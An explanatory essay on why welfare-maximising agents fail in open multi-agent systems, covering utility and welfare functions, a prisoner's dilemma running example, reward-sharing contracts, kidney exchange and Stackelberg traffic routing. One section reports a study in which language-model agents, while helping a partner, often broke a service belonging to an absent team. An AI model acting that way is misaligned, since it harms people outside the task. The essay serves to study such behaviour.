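# Why welfare-maximising strategies fail in open multi-agent systems, and what works on agents with their own goals

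## Open systems, welfare functions and self-interested agents

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in a shared environment, where the result for each depends partly on what the others do. Examples include bidding programs on an electronic market and robots that carry goods around a warehouse. Research on these systems borrows from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and from welfare economics, the study of how well off a whole society is. A long-standing question is how to build the agents so that the system as a whole does well. An obvious proposal is to program each agent to do whatever is best for the whole group, but how well that works depends heavily on who built the other agents.

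### Open and closed systems

When one company builds every robot in its warehouse, it can settle most conflicts between them in software. If two robots might collide at a crossing, the company can give them a traffic rule, which works because both robots run it. Computer scientists call such rules social laws. The designer fixes them before the robots start moving, and each robot then plans its own route within them. The laws guarantee that a robot can reach any goal they allow, provided that every other robot obeys them too. In *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, a survey of methods for writing such rules down, Artikis and Pitt observe that the approach assumes this compliance. The assumption is modest in a closed system, where one party owns all the agents and wrote their code.

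An open system is a multi-agent system whose members come from different parties and have no common goal. Artikis and Pitt call a system open if its members' internal architecture is not public, they do not necessarily share a notion of global utility (a common measure of how well the whole system is doing), and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. Because the architecture is hidden, an outsider can infer an agent's aims only from its behaviour. Without a shared measure of success, an agent may break the system's rules just because doing so serves its own goal.

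Many authors also require that agents can join and leave an open system freely. Artikis and Pitt leave this out of their definition, which is sensible because a market with a fixed set of ten traders from ten rival firms has all the difficulties that matter here.

Agents may also break rules unintentionally, because of bugs or unreliable communication channels, as Artikis, Sergot, Pitt and colleagues (2016) note in *Specifying and Executing Open Multi-agent Systems*. Better engineering could in principle fix these problems, but it would not stop an agent that works perfectly and breaks a rule because its owner profits.

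An agent's principal is its owner, or more exactly the person or organisation it acts for. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents of different principals to work together, distinguishes the two kinds of system by authority. A system is multi-principal if at least two independent principals have agents in it and none of them has authority over the others' agents. If two robots of one firm clash, the firm can overrule both, but a clash between robots of different firms has to be settled by negotiation, by an arbitration policy that both firms accepted beforehand, or by an arbiter they both recognise.

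Online shopping now provides examples. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* describes a connector that lets Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent, search Walmart's catalogue, fill a cart and, with the customer's permission, complete the order. Muse can also question Sparky, Walmart's own shopping assistant, so two agents from different developers interact on a platform that one of those developers owns. A shopper who asks Muse to compare three televisions presumably wants the best one for the money, but Walmart also earns money from sponsored product placements, and Digiday raises the question of what will happen to those when an outside agent chooses the product. Walmart writes of a "multi-agent ecosystem" and has announced integrations with ChatGPT and Gemini. Amazon, by contrast, blocked Muse in September after Meta, by Amazon's account, declined to remove Amazon's site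 from Muse's shopping service. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents in general.

### Utility and welfare

An agent's utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how good the outcome is for that agent, given the agent's goal. *u*₁ is the utility of agent 1, *u*₂ that of agent 2, and so on. A welfare function combines all the agents' utilities into a single score for the outcome. It is the natural tool for a designer, meaning someone who builds the platform or some of the agents and wants the whole system to do well.

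The simplest welfare function, and the usual one in research on multi-agent systems, is the utilitarian sum:

*W*(sum) = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

The main alternative comes from the theory of bargaining and bears the name of the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies gains:

*W*(Nash) = (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what agents 1 and 2 each get if they reach no agreement, and together they form the disagreement point. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which tests language models on a variant of the board game Diplomacy, adds the condition that no agent's gain may be negative. Without it, two losses would multiply into a positive score. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that the formulas differ mainly in that the product depends on what each party gains over the status quo, while the sum does not.

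*Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, by Endriss and Maudet, gives an example in which the sum of utilities and the Nash product favour different outcomes. Bob has an empty glass, worth 3 to him, and Mary has a bottle of wine, worth 7 to her, so the sum is 10. If they swap, Bob values the wine at 12 and Mary values the glass at 5. The sum rises to 17, the highest possible, but Mary loses 2. With the starting position as the disagreement point, the Nash product excludes the swap because Mary's gain is negative. It also excludes giving both things to one person, because the other would be left with nothing, so the glass and the wine stay where they are. Endriss and Maudet make the general point that agents who cannot pay one another cannot always negotiate their way to the highest sum unless one of them accepts a loss.

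Another weakness of the sum is that it only makes sense if everyone's utilities are on the same scale. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) warns that utility functions that merely represent preferences are not guaranteed to be. If Mary's preferences stayed the same but her utilities were measured in units a tenth the size, the wine would be worth 70 to her and the glass 50, and the swap would now lower the sum from 73 to 62. The ranking by Nash product would not change, because changing one agent's units multiplies every product by the same factor.

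A welfare-maximising agent chooses the action that gives the highest value of a welfare function, regardless of what the other agents do. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of systems of language models, describes cooperative models as "an optimistic team" that looks for the combination of actions with the highest joint welfare. This is optimistic because welfare depends on every agent's action, and each agent controls only its own.

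### Self-interested agents

The phrase "individually rational" has two meanings in this literature, and an agent can be individually rational in one sense but not the other. Some authors use it, or plain "rational", for an agent that maximises its own utility. Economists usually mean that an agent ends up no worse off than if it had not taken part. Baumann (2022) uses the economists' meaning in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* when he says that maximising the sum of utilities sometimes violates individual rationality.

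Self-interest and willingness to take part need separate terms. A self-interested agent maximises its own utility. An agent's outside option is what it gets by staying out, and its participation constraint is that taking part must give it at least as much. Mary's outside option is worth 7 and the swap would give her 5, so the swap fails her participation constraint. A swap worth 8 to her would satisfy it, but as a self-interested agent she would still turn it down if somebody else offered 9.

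A self-interested agent in this sense need not be greedy, because the utility it maximises can be any goal its principal gave it. A charity's purchasing agent is self-interested if it pursues only the charity's purposes. Endriss and Maudet list several rules by which an agent might accept or reject a deal, and two of them are quite selfless. A "disciple" accepts only deals that benefit one particular other agent, its guru. A "team worker" wants its team's total utility to rise. Both are self-interested if the goal behind an agent's choices counts as its utility. Either will reject a deal that is excellent for the system but bad for the guru or the team, so a designer who wants to raise the system's total utility has the same problem with them as with greedy agents.

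An agent can be self-interested without scheming or even reasoning about other agents. Its developer need only have tuned it to do well by the developer's own measure. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy those systems without coordinating first. Even if each system serves its company faithfully, the two systems can conflict because their companies' interests conflict.

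### The running game

A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when such agents meet. Two agents, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's. The payoffs come from *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
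| **A defects** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

In a warehouse shared by robots from several firms, a robot could cooperate by returning a tool to its place after use, or defect by dropping it wherever the job ended. Defecting saves that robot time, but the next robot fails at its task.

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If B defects, A loses 10 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting in both cases, by 8 in the first and 5 in the second. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for B.

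The total payoff, by contrast, rises with the number of agents that cooperate, from −10 if neither does to 0 if only one does (the 10 and the −10 cancel) and 4 if both do. The Nash product is also highest for mutual cooperation. If an agent that stays out gets 0, mutual cooperation scores 2 × 2 = 4, and every other outcome is excluded because it leaves at least one agent below 0. Without the condition on negative gains, mutual defection would score highest, at (−5) × (−5) = 25.

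An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, the strategies *s*\* form an equilibrium if, for every agent *i* and every other strategy *s*ᵢ open to it,

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*)

where *s*₋ᵢ\* stands for the strategies of all the agents other than *i*. Mutual cooperation fails this test, because either agent can move from 2 to 10 by defecting. The two lopsided outcomes fail it as well, since the cooperator can cut its loss from 10 to 5. That leaves mutual defection, where an agent that switched to cooperation would fall from −5 to −10. So the only equilibrium of a single round is the outcome with the lowest total in the table. It also breaks the participation constraint if staying out is worth 0: both agents would have done better never to have met.

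In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all are better off if all cooperate. Baumann gives a slightly wider definition for two-player games, and the running game meets all of its conditions. Mutual cooperation gives each player a higher payoff than mutual defection (2 against −5), being the lone cooperator (2 against −10), or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2 against an average of 0). The players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect, which Baumann calls greed (the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator) and fear (the loss an agent avoids by not cooperating with a defector). The running game has both, with greed at 8 and fear at 5.

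This makes it harder than a game with fear alone. In the stag hunt, another standard example, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner does, so a believable promise to cooperate may be enough to make both cooperate. In the running game, the same promise makes matters worse, because an agent gains 8 by defecting if its partner cooperates, but only 5 if its partner defects.

A designer who programs agents to maximise total welfare gets the 4 only if the other agents also cooperate, and nothing in an open system makes them do so. Self-interested agents respond to their own payoffs, so a designer who wants them to cooperate has to change the payoff from defecting.

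## What maximising a welfare function takes for granted

A designer who programs only A to maximise total welfare has arranged half of the best outcome in the running game. The other half goes missing for a reason that applies to open systems in general, and the argument has four premises:

1. A welfare optimum is a joint choice. It specifies an action for every agent, and the system reaches it only if every agent takes the specified action.
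2. A designer chooses the actions of its own agents and nobody else's.
3. Each of the other agents answers with the action that is best for itself.
4. In a social dilemma, the action that is best for an agent differs from the one that the optimum requires of it.

It follows that in a social dilemma the other agents do not do their part, and the system misses the optimum.

Welfare *W*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) depends on the actions of all *n* agents, so finding the optimum means maximising over all of them jointly. The designer of agent 1 can maximise only over *a*₁ and must take the other actions as given. In the running game, A's cooperation raises the total whatever B does, so a welfare-maximising A always cooperates. A self-interested B defects, so the total is 0 and A loses 10.

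Zero is still better than the −10 that two self-interested agents would produce. The conclusion is only that the system misses the optimum, and a designer might accept that if somebody were willing to bear A's loss.

### Control over choices and goals

Many systems maximise welfare successfully, but their designers usually control more than their own few agents. In *Welfare Engineering in Practice*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues distinguish three degrees of control. A designer with agent scope controls a single agent. A designer with mechanism scope controls the rules of interaction but none of the agents. A designer with system scope controls the rules and all the agents, like a firm that builds every robot in its warehouse. They add that a designer may also control the rules and only some of the agents.

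Such a firm can compute the best joint plan and send each robot its part. If the robots learn their behaviour, the firm can train them together. Many joint training methods give the learning algorithm every agent's observations and actions, although after training each agent acts only on its own observations.

The firm can also leave the choices to the robots and set their goals. The simplest way is a team reward, which pays every agent the total welfare *W*. It gives all agents the right goal but is hard to learn from, because an agent that makes a good move may see its reward fall when ninety-nine others make bad ones. Wolpert and Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), proposed to pay each agent for the difference it makes:

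*D*ᵢ = *W*(all actions as taken) − *W*(the same, with agent *i*'s action replaced by a fixed default)

They called their main version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. This reward, *D*ᵢ, is the actual welfare *W* minus roughly what welfare would have been if agent *i* "had never existed". The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so any change in its action that raises *D*ᵢ raises *W* by the same amount. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a system "factored" if no agent can raise its private reward in a way that lowers total welfare.

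A team reward has this property too, but the subtraction in the difference reward removes much of the variation caused by other agents, which makes it easier for an agent to see the effect of its own action. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes this as a better signal-to-noise ratio. Team rewards also need a lot of communication. In a large computer network, every router would have to know the throughput of the entire network at every step.

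With defection as the default action, A's difference reward in the running game is 4 for cooperating with a cooperator (4 − 0), 10 for cooperating with a defector (0 − (−10)), and 0 for defecting. An agent trained on this reward therefore cooperates whatever B does. But the reward is used only to train A, and A's principal still loses 10 when B defects. B will cooperate as well only if its developer trains it on the same kind of reward, which would mean giving up a gain of 8 whenever A cooperates.

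Welfare engineers design the rules agents interact under and also the agents' goals, in the form of criteria for accepting or rejecting deals. For example, if every agent accepts any deal that either benefits it or reduces inequality, negotiations lead, under certain conditions, to an allocation that balances high total welfare against the position of the worst off. Chevaleyre and colleagues contrast this approach with mechanism design, the branch of economics that takes participants' interests as fixed and looks for rules, such as those of an auction, that lead to a good outcome.

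The engineer also chooses the welfare function to suit the application. If a user has several programs looking for the same answer and needs only one to succeed, a sensible function counts only the most successful program, although that would be a poor way to judge a human society.

Chevaleyre and colleagues discuss three applications: online auctions, the sharing of images from a satellite that several users paid for, and units that patrol the terrain of a computer game. The designer controls the whole system, including the agents, only in the game. In the other two, the designer controls the rules but not the participating agents, and so cannot decide which deals they accept.

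An older simulation shows what a designer can gain by setting the goals of every agent. In *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, Hogg and Jennings had six agents fight fires in a simulated park, each with its own region and a few bulldozers it could lend. They gave every agent one weight for its own utility and another for everyone else's. When all six had the same settings, the park lost the least land if the two weights were equal. Agents that ignored their own utility did worse because they never asked for a bulldozer, even when a neighbour could spare one. Hogg and Jennings then replaced a quarter, half or three-quarters of the agents with selfish ones. A few selfish agents among selfless ones helped because they used the spare bulldozers, but the park lost more land as their number grew.

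### Control over information

A welfare function needs every agent's utility as an input, and in an open system those utilities are private. In a simulation, the designer can let each agent read the others' rewards. But *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) points out that real self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

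Their own method does not need reports. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees the others do. In two of three test games, agents trained this way did as well as agents that could see the true rewards. However, the method recovers another agent's reward only when both agents have the same reward function, as all agents did in the main experiments. When goals differ, an agent instead estimates what it would have gained in the other's place. For example, a delivery robot would judge a cleaning robot by the number of parcels it delivered.

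Private information causes problems even when a designer fully controls the decision, as in kidney exchange. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but medically incompatible. Two such patients can swap donors. Hospitals pool their lists of patients and donors, and a central algorithm looks for the set of swaps that treats the most patients. But *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (2015) explains that a hospital can report only part of its list and match the remaining patients in-house.

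Suppose seven patients are numbered 1 to 7, and each can swap donors only with the patients numbered just before and just after. Hospital X has patients 2, 3 and 7, hospital Y has 1, 5 and 6, and hospital Z has only patient 4. The algorithm can arrange at most three swaps, which treat six patients. Any set of three swaps leaves out one odd-numbered patient, who must belong to X or Y.

X can protect itself by hiding patients 2 and 3 and swapping their donors in-house. The algorithm then pairs 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and all three of X's patients get a kidney. Y can do the same by hiding 5 and 6. Neither hospital ever gets fewer kidneys for its patients by hiding, whatever the other does. But if both hide, patients 1, 4 and 7 have nobody left to swap with, and four people get kidneys instead of six.

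*Mix and Match* (2010) cites reports from the Alliance for Paired Donation, an American exchange programme, that hospitals carried out internal swaps instead of the ones the programme had assigned. The economists Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth argued that this problem gets worse as programmes expand beyond their home regions. According to *Opting Into Optimal Matchings* (2016), they worried that hospitals with few other dealings with each other cannot be sure that joining will serve their own patients better than the best internal matching.

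The designer could choose a strategy-proof algorithm, under which no hospital can gain by misreporting, so hospitals would have no reason to hide anyone. But Ashlagi and Roth proved that a strategy-proof algorithm that also meets every hospital's participation constraint cannot guarantee more than half of the largest possible number of transplants. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024), which reports the theorem, adds that such an algorithm cannot guarantee more than seven-eighths even if it uses chance.

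These limits concern the worst case. *Mix and Match* mentions a more hopeful result by Ashlagi and colleagues, which shows that an algorithm can maximise the number of patients treated and meet the participation constraints if the designer tolerates a small expected gain from hiding.

### How much control over goals is enough

A designer does not need agents that care about total welfare as much as it does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out how far agents' interests have to overlap before they cooperate. In their scheme the agents sign a contract under which each keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent *i* then receives

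*r*ᵢ′ = *s* × *r*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

The self-interest level of a game is the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant, meaning that no agent can do better by defecting, whatever the others do. When the level is near 1, agents need to transfer only a small share of their rewards to one another. The lowest possible level for *n* agents is 1/*n*, at which each agent receives an equal part of the total and can gain only by raising total welfare.

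In the running game there are two agents, so each receives *s* times its own payoff plus (1 − *s*) times the other's. The contract covers losses as well as gains. A's payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 10 − 20*s* |
| **A defects** | 20*s* − 10 | −5 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 20*s* − 10, so *s* can be at most 0.6. Against a defector, the condition is 10 − 20*s* ≥ −5, so *s* can be at most 0.75. Both conditions must hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6. At that share, an agent that exploits a cooperator keeps 6 of its 10 and takes on 4 of the other agent's loss, which leaves it with 2, the same as if it had cooperated. At any smaller share, defecting is strictly worse.

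This requirement is demanding, because two agents that pooled everything would each keep a share of 0.5, and in the running game they can keep only slightly more. The prisoner's dilemma in Willis and colleagues' own example has a level of 0.75. It pays each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Both agents have to accept the contract. Suppose only A promises to hand over 40 per cent of its gains and losses, while B keeps all of its own. A still prefers to defect, because a fixed cut does not change which action earns it more. B would now do better to cooperate with a defecting A. If B cooperates, it loses 10 and receives 4, for a net loss of 6. If it defects, it loses 5 and takes on 2 of A's loss, for a total loss of 7. A would therefore finish with 6 and B with −6. Without a contract each would have −5,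 so B would refuse to sign.

If both sign at a share just below 0.6, each goes from −5 to 2, so self-interested agents have good reason to agree. But they need a currency that both value equally and a way to make the agreement binding. A reward that a developer adds in training to make an agent care about others has neither requirement. It may make the agent cooperate, but nobody compensates the agent's owner for the loss. Willis and colleagues conclude that independent, self-interested agents may have no rational reason to adopt such a reward.

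Cooperation can be harder to achieve in larger groups, depending on who affects whom. If each agent's cooperation benefits all the others equally, the share of rewards that agents can keep in Willis and colleagues' example falls from 0.75 with two agents to 0.6 with three, and by their formula to 0.25 with ten. If the agents instead form a ring in which each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, and each transfers reward only to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, they can keep three-quarters of their rewards however large the ring is.

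These calculations work for games with a payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their actions change the environment. No formula gives the self-interest level in these games, so they estimated it by experiment. They first trained agents only on their own rewards, which usually made the agents selfish. Then they gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept, until the group's total reward was statistically as good as the best they had measured. They did this in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for groups of learning agents.

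| Environment | Agents | What cooperation involves | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | Leaving some apples unpicked so that more can grow | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | Cleaning a river, for no reward, so that apples can grow | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Eating the mushrooms that reward other agents too | None: not a social dilemma |

With seven agents, complete pooling would mean that each agent keeps 0.14 of its own reward. An agent that keeps 0.29 values its own apples about two and a half times as much as another agent's. In Commons Harvest, the average total reward rose abruptly from 295 when agents kept 0.33 to 540 when they kept 0.29. In Clean Up, one of the recorded agents became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and receiving all its reward from the others.

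The estimates are based on five training runs per environment and a deliberately difficult start, in which the agents had to abandon selfish habits. Agents that had previously trained alone learned to cooperate at slightly higher shares, but more slowly.

### Games in which self-interest leads to the optimum

Willis and colleagues found that reward sharing brought no improvement in the game Externality Mushrooms because the agents were failing to pursue their own interests, rather than facing a social dilemma. An agent can eat a red mushroom, worth 1 to that agent alone, or a green one, worth 2 divided among all five agents. Each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later, when the others eat the new ones. Over a whole game, this makes green mushrooms the better choice even for a selfish agent. Agents given ordinary training did not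 learn to account for the delayed benefit and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms.

Self-interest and the optimum can also coincide in the stag hunt. Two agents each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both take part, and gathering mushrooms, which is safe. The total payoff is highest when both hunt, and neither then gains by switching. But both gathering is also an equilibrium, and learning agents often end up there because hunting alone leaves an agent worse off than gathering.

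Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, showed that a designer who controls only one of the agents can improve the odds. They made that agent prosocial by giving it the utility

*U*ᵢ = (1 − α) × *R*ᵢ + α × *R*ⱼ

where *R*ᵢ is its own reward, *R*ⱼ its partner's, and α the weight it gives to the partner. Suppose hunting together pays 2 each, gathering always pays 1, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability of at least 0.75. A prosocial agent with α = 0.5 needs a probability of only 0.375, because it also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone. It therefore hunts in many situations where a selfish agent would not. Its partner sees this, becomes more confident, and may begin to hunt as well.

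Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that when either agent gives more weight to the other's reward, the pair ends up hunting from a wider range of initial expectations. In their two-agent simulations, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Even an owner who cares only about its own agent's reward can therefore gain by making that agent prosocial.

The effect was less reliable in groups of five. One prosocial agent helped a great deal if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the other four dealt only with it. When every agent dealt with every other, even several prosocial agents might make little difference. The same was true in a "weak-link" game, where the group's success depends on the member that makes the least effort.

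An agent with α = 0.5 would also cooperate in the running game, but a partner confident of this would have even more reason to defect. So a designer should find out which kind of game its agents are playing before giving up on welfare maximisation.

### Agents that help without being asked

The premise that other agents look after themselves may also be wrong. Many agents in a future market might run on models from a few developers. If those developers trained their models to cooperate, agents with different owners could be similarly inclined to cooperate, and the market would behave more like a closed system.

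Some evidence suggests that language models help one another unprompted. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), an October preprint, put pairs of agents in a shared code repository. Each agent had its own task and score, with no reward for helping, but one agent's task depended on something that only the other could provide. Across four models from different developers, the other agent helped outside the set procedure for such requests on 47 per cent of tasks, with rates for individual models between about 29 and 70 per cent. It refused outright on fewer than 2 per cent.

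Helping did little harm to these agents' own work. The helpers still passed about 98 per cent of the tests on it, while a cooperator in the running game gives up a payoff of 8 or 5. Choudhury and colleagues then gave one model fewer turns to finish its own work, and it stopped helping. It helped on 86 per cent of tasks when it had 15 turns, 43 per cent when it had 8, and none when it had 4.

Helping a partner did not always serve the wider system either. In some tasks, the obvious way to help would break a service that belonged to an absent team, though a safe alternative always existed. On those tasks, 44 per cent of the favours harmed that team. One of the four models almost always avoided the harm. The others often helped their partner at the absent team's expense, so they were far from maximising a welfare function.

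Recent models have been less cooperative when cooperating means a definite loss in their own payoff. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma, and all six defected throughout when they played a single round under the ordinary rules.

Training by the developer also does not settle what an agent will do, because the user supplies its goal. In the Helpful Agent study, favours fell from 86 per cent to zero when the researchers told agents to change only what their own task required. Telling agents with only 4 turns to help if possible raised favours from zero to 87 per cent. The same model's helpfulness depended on its instructions, and in an open system each principal writes the instructions for its own agent. Prosocial prompts and fine-tuning therefore depend on the goodwill of users and developers, as Tewolde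 and colleagues observe.

Competition discourages that goodwill. In a single round of the running game, a self-interested agent earns more than a cooperative one would against the same partner, so owners who compare results will prefer the self-interested agent, however many cooperators the market has. A developer could refuse to supply self-interested agents, but its customers could then go to a competitor, unless nearly every developer refused.

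## What happens when only some agents maximise welfare

Some designers will build welfare-maximising agents despite the competition, perhaps because they answer for a whole system, as a city's traffic authority does. Their agents then share the system with self-interested ones. People who say that this approach fails may mean any of four things:

1. The system misses the optimum.
2. Other agents exploit the welfare-maximisers, whose principals would have done better with self-interested agents.
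3. Self-interested agents replace the welfare-maximisers over time.
4. Total welfare falls below what self-interested agents alone would have produced.

A fall in total welfare would be the most serious of these, because it defeats the purpose of building such agents at all.

### Exploitation in the running game

A welfare-maximising agent A cooperates even when a self-interested agent B defects, because their total payoff is then 0 rather than −10. A gets −10 and B gets 10. If A were also self-interested, each would get −5. A's cooperation therefore leaves its principal 5 worse off and B 15 better off.

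The total rises by 10, so the system gains from A's presence. A's principal does not gain, and a principal that cared only about its own payoff would never deploy such an agent. If the two agents had to play, a principal that gave B's payoff more than a third of the weight of its own might deploy one. But if A can stay out, leaving both agents with 0, even a principal that values the two payoffs equally has no reason to send A in, because the total is 0 either way.

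### Selection against cooperators

In a large market, the same payoffs determine which kind of agent spreads. Suppose a share *u* of the agents always cooperates, as welfare-maximisers do in this game, and the rest defect. Agents meet at random and each pair plays one round. On average,

a cooperator gets 2*u* − 10(1 − *u*) = 12*u* − 10

a defector gets 10*u* − 5(1 − *u*) = 15*u* − 5

The defector's lead is 5 + 3*u*, which is positive for every mix of agents.

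| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's average | Defector's average | Average over all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 8.5 | 1.57 |
| 50% | −4 | 2.5 | −0.75 |
| 10% | −8.8 | −3.5 | −4.03 |

Selection can work in several ways. Owners may copy whichever agent earns more, customers may move to the developer that sells it, or firms with losing agents may run out of money. A standard model of all these processes is the replicator equation, in which a type of agent spreads in proportion to its lead over the others:

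d*u*/d*t* = *u*(1 − *u*) × (cooperator's average − defector's average) = −*u*(1 − *u*)(5 + 3*u*)

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture of cooperators and defectors, so the share of cooperators falls until none are left. A market of only cooperators would stay that way until the first defector arrived.

Each owner that switches raises its own payoff, from 0.8 to 8.5 in the market with 90 per cent cooperators. But every switch lowers the average payoff across all agents, and once everybody has switched, they all get −5. CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, found a similar tendency in language models, where the more cooperative models die out when no mechanism protects them.

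The calculation assumes that agents cannot choose their partners or react to a partner's past behaviour, and that an agent's survival depends on its earnings. A public authority that pays for its agents out of taxes could keep losing 10 a round for as long as voters allowed it.

### Control over part of the traffic

In the running example, A's designer cannot control B's half of the optimum. Other systems can reach the optimum even when one party controls only part of the system. Road traffic is the best-studied example.

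Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. On the fast road, the delay equals the share of cars that use it, so it is 0.3 if 30 per cent of them do and 1 if they all do. On the slow road, the delay is always 1. Selfish drivers all take the fast road, because it is never worse than the slow one, and everyone's delay is 1. The average delay is lowest when half the cars take each road. It is then 0.75, because the delay is 0.5 on the fast road and 1 on the slow road.

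Suppose a traffic authority controls a share α of the cars, up to one half, and sends them all down the slow road. The other drivers stay on the fast road, where the delay is now 1 − α. The average delay is

α × 1 + (1 − α) × (1 − α) = α + (1 − α)²

The authority can lower the average travel time without persuading any of the drivers it doesn't control to change roads. Controlling a tenth of the cars lowers the average from 1 to 0.91, controlling a quarter lowers it to 0.8125, and controlling half lowers it to 0.75, which is the optimum.

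At the optimum, the controlled cars take twice as long as the others. Unlike A's principal in the running game, their owners have lost nothing, because their delay was also 1 when everybody was selfish. But any controlled car could halve its journey by leaving the scheme, so selection works against these cars too, unless the authority can compel or pay them.

This kind of control is called Stackelberg routing, after a model in which one player, the leader, moves first. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) describes the leader as a central authority that assigns routes to a fraction of the travellers and anticipates how the rest will respond. Success is usually measured by the price of anarchy, which is the resulting total delay divided by the lowest possible total. Without any control, the two-road example has a price of anarchy of 1 ÷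 0.75, or 4/3. No uncontrolled network has a higher price of anarchy if its delays are linear, meaning that each road's delay is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic.

Researchers have proved guarantees for two simple rules. Under "largest latency first", the leader works out the optimal traffic plan and uses its own cars to fill the slowest routes in it. Under "scale", the leader sends a share α of the optimal traffic along every route. With half the cars under control in the two-road example, largest latency first reaches the optimum of 0.75, but scale reaches only 0.8125 because it wastes half of its cars on the fast road.

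*Stackelberg Strategies for Atomic Congestion Games* reports the guarantees that Tim Roughgarden proved for the largest-latency-first strategy on parallel roads, which all run from the same start to the same destination. Kolarich and Mehr (2022) give the guarantee for the scale strategy in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*. It holds on networks of any shape if the delays are linear.

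| Network | Delays | Rule | Price of anarchy is at most | With α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | Linear | Largest latency first | 4/(3 + α) | 1.14 |
| Parallel roads | Any | Largest latency first | 1/α | 2 |
| Any | Linear | Scale | (1 + √(1 − α))² / (1 + 2√(1 − α)) | 1.21 |

No such guarantee exists for every network and every kind of delay. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* constructs a family of networks in which the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the size of the network, whatever the leader does. Even on parallel roads, finding the best routes for the controlled cars is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

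Kolarich and Mehr adapted the scale rule to self-driving cars, which can follow one another closely and so take up less road. Following closely does not help much if the cars choose their routes selfishly. If each self-driving car adds half as much delay as a human-driven one, the guarantee for all-selfish traffic weakens from 4/3 to 2.

The leader's goal also matters. Suppose a fleet owned half the cars in the two-road example and cared only about their average delay. It would send half of its cars down the slow road to reduce the delay for its other cars. Its average delay would fall from 1 to 0.875, and the average for all traffic would fall from 1 to 0.8125. So a large self-interested owner may achieve some of the reduction in delay that the authority would.

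But an agent that commits first may also use its position against others. In *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game*, Goldberg and Polpinit (2007) consider two firms, one with 60 per cent of the traffic and the other with 40. Both can use two roads. The delay on the first equals its share of the total traffic, and the delay on the second is always 1.2. If the firms choose at the same time, the total delay is 0.88. If the larger firm commits first, it puts all its cars on the first road, and the smaller firm moves a quarter of its cars to the second. The larger firm's delay falls from 0.56 to 0.54, the smaller firm's rises from 0.32 to 0.39, and the total rises to 0.93. For two firms on parallel roads with linear delays, Goldberg and Polpinit proved that a selfish leader can raise the total by at most a factor of 1.322.

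### Altruists without a leader

A welfare-maximising car can, without direction from an authority, choose the route that adds least to everyone's total delay, given where the other cars are. Traffic researchers call such a driver an altruist. In the two-road example, altruists make the same choice as the authority. As long as more than half of the traffic is on the fast road, one more car there delays the others by more time than it saves itself.

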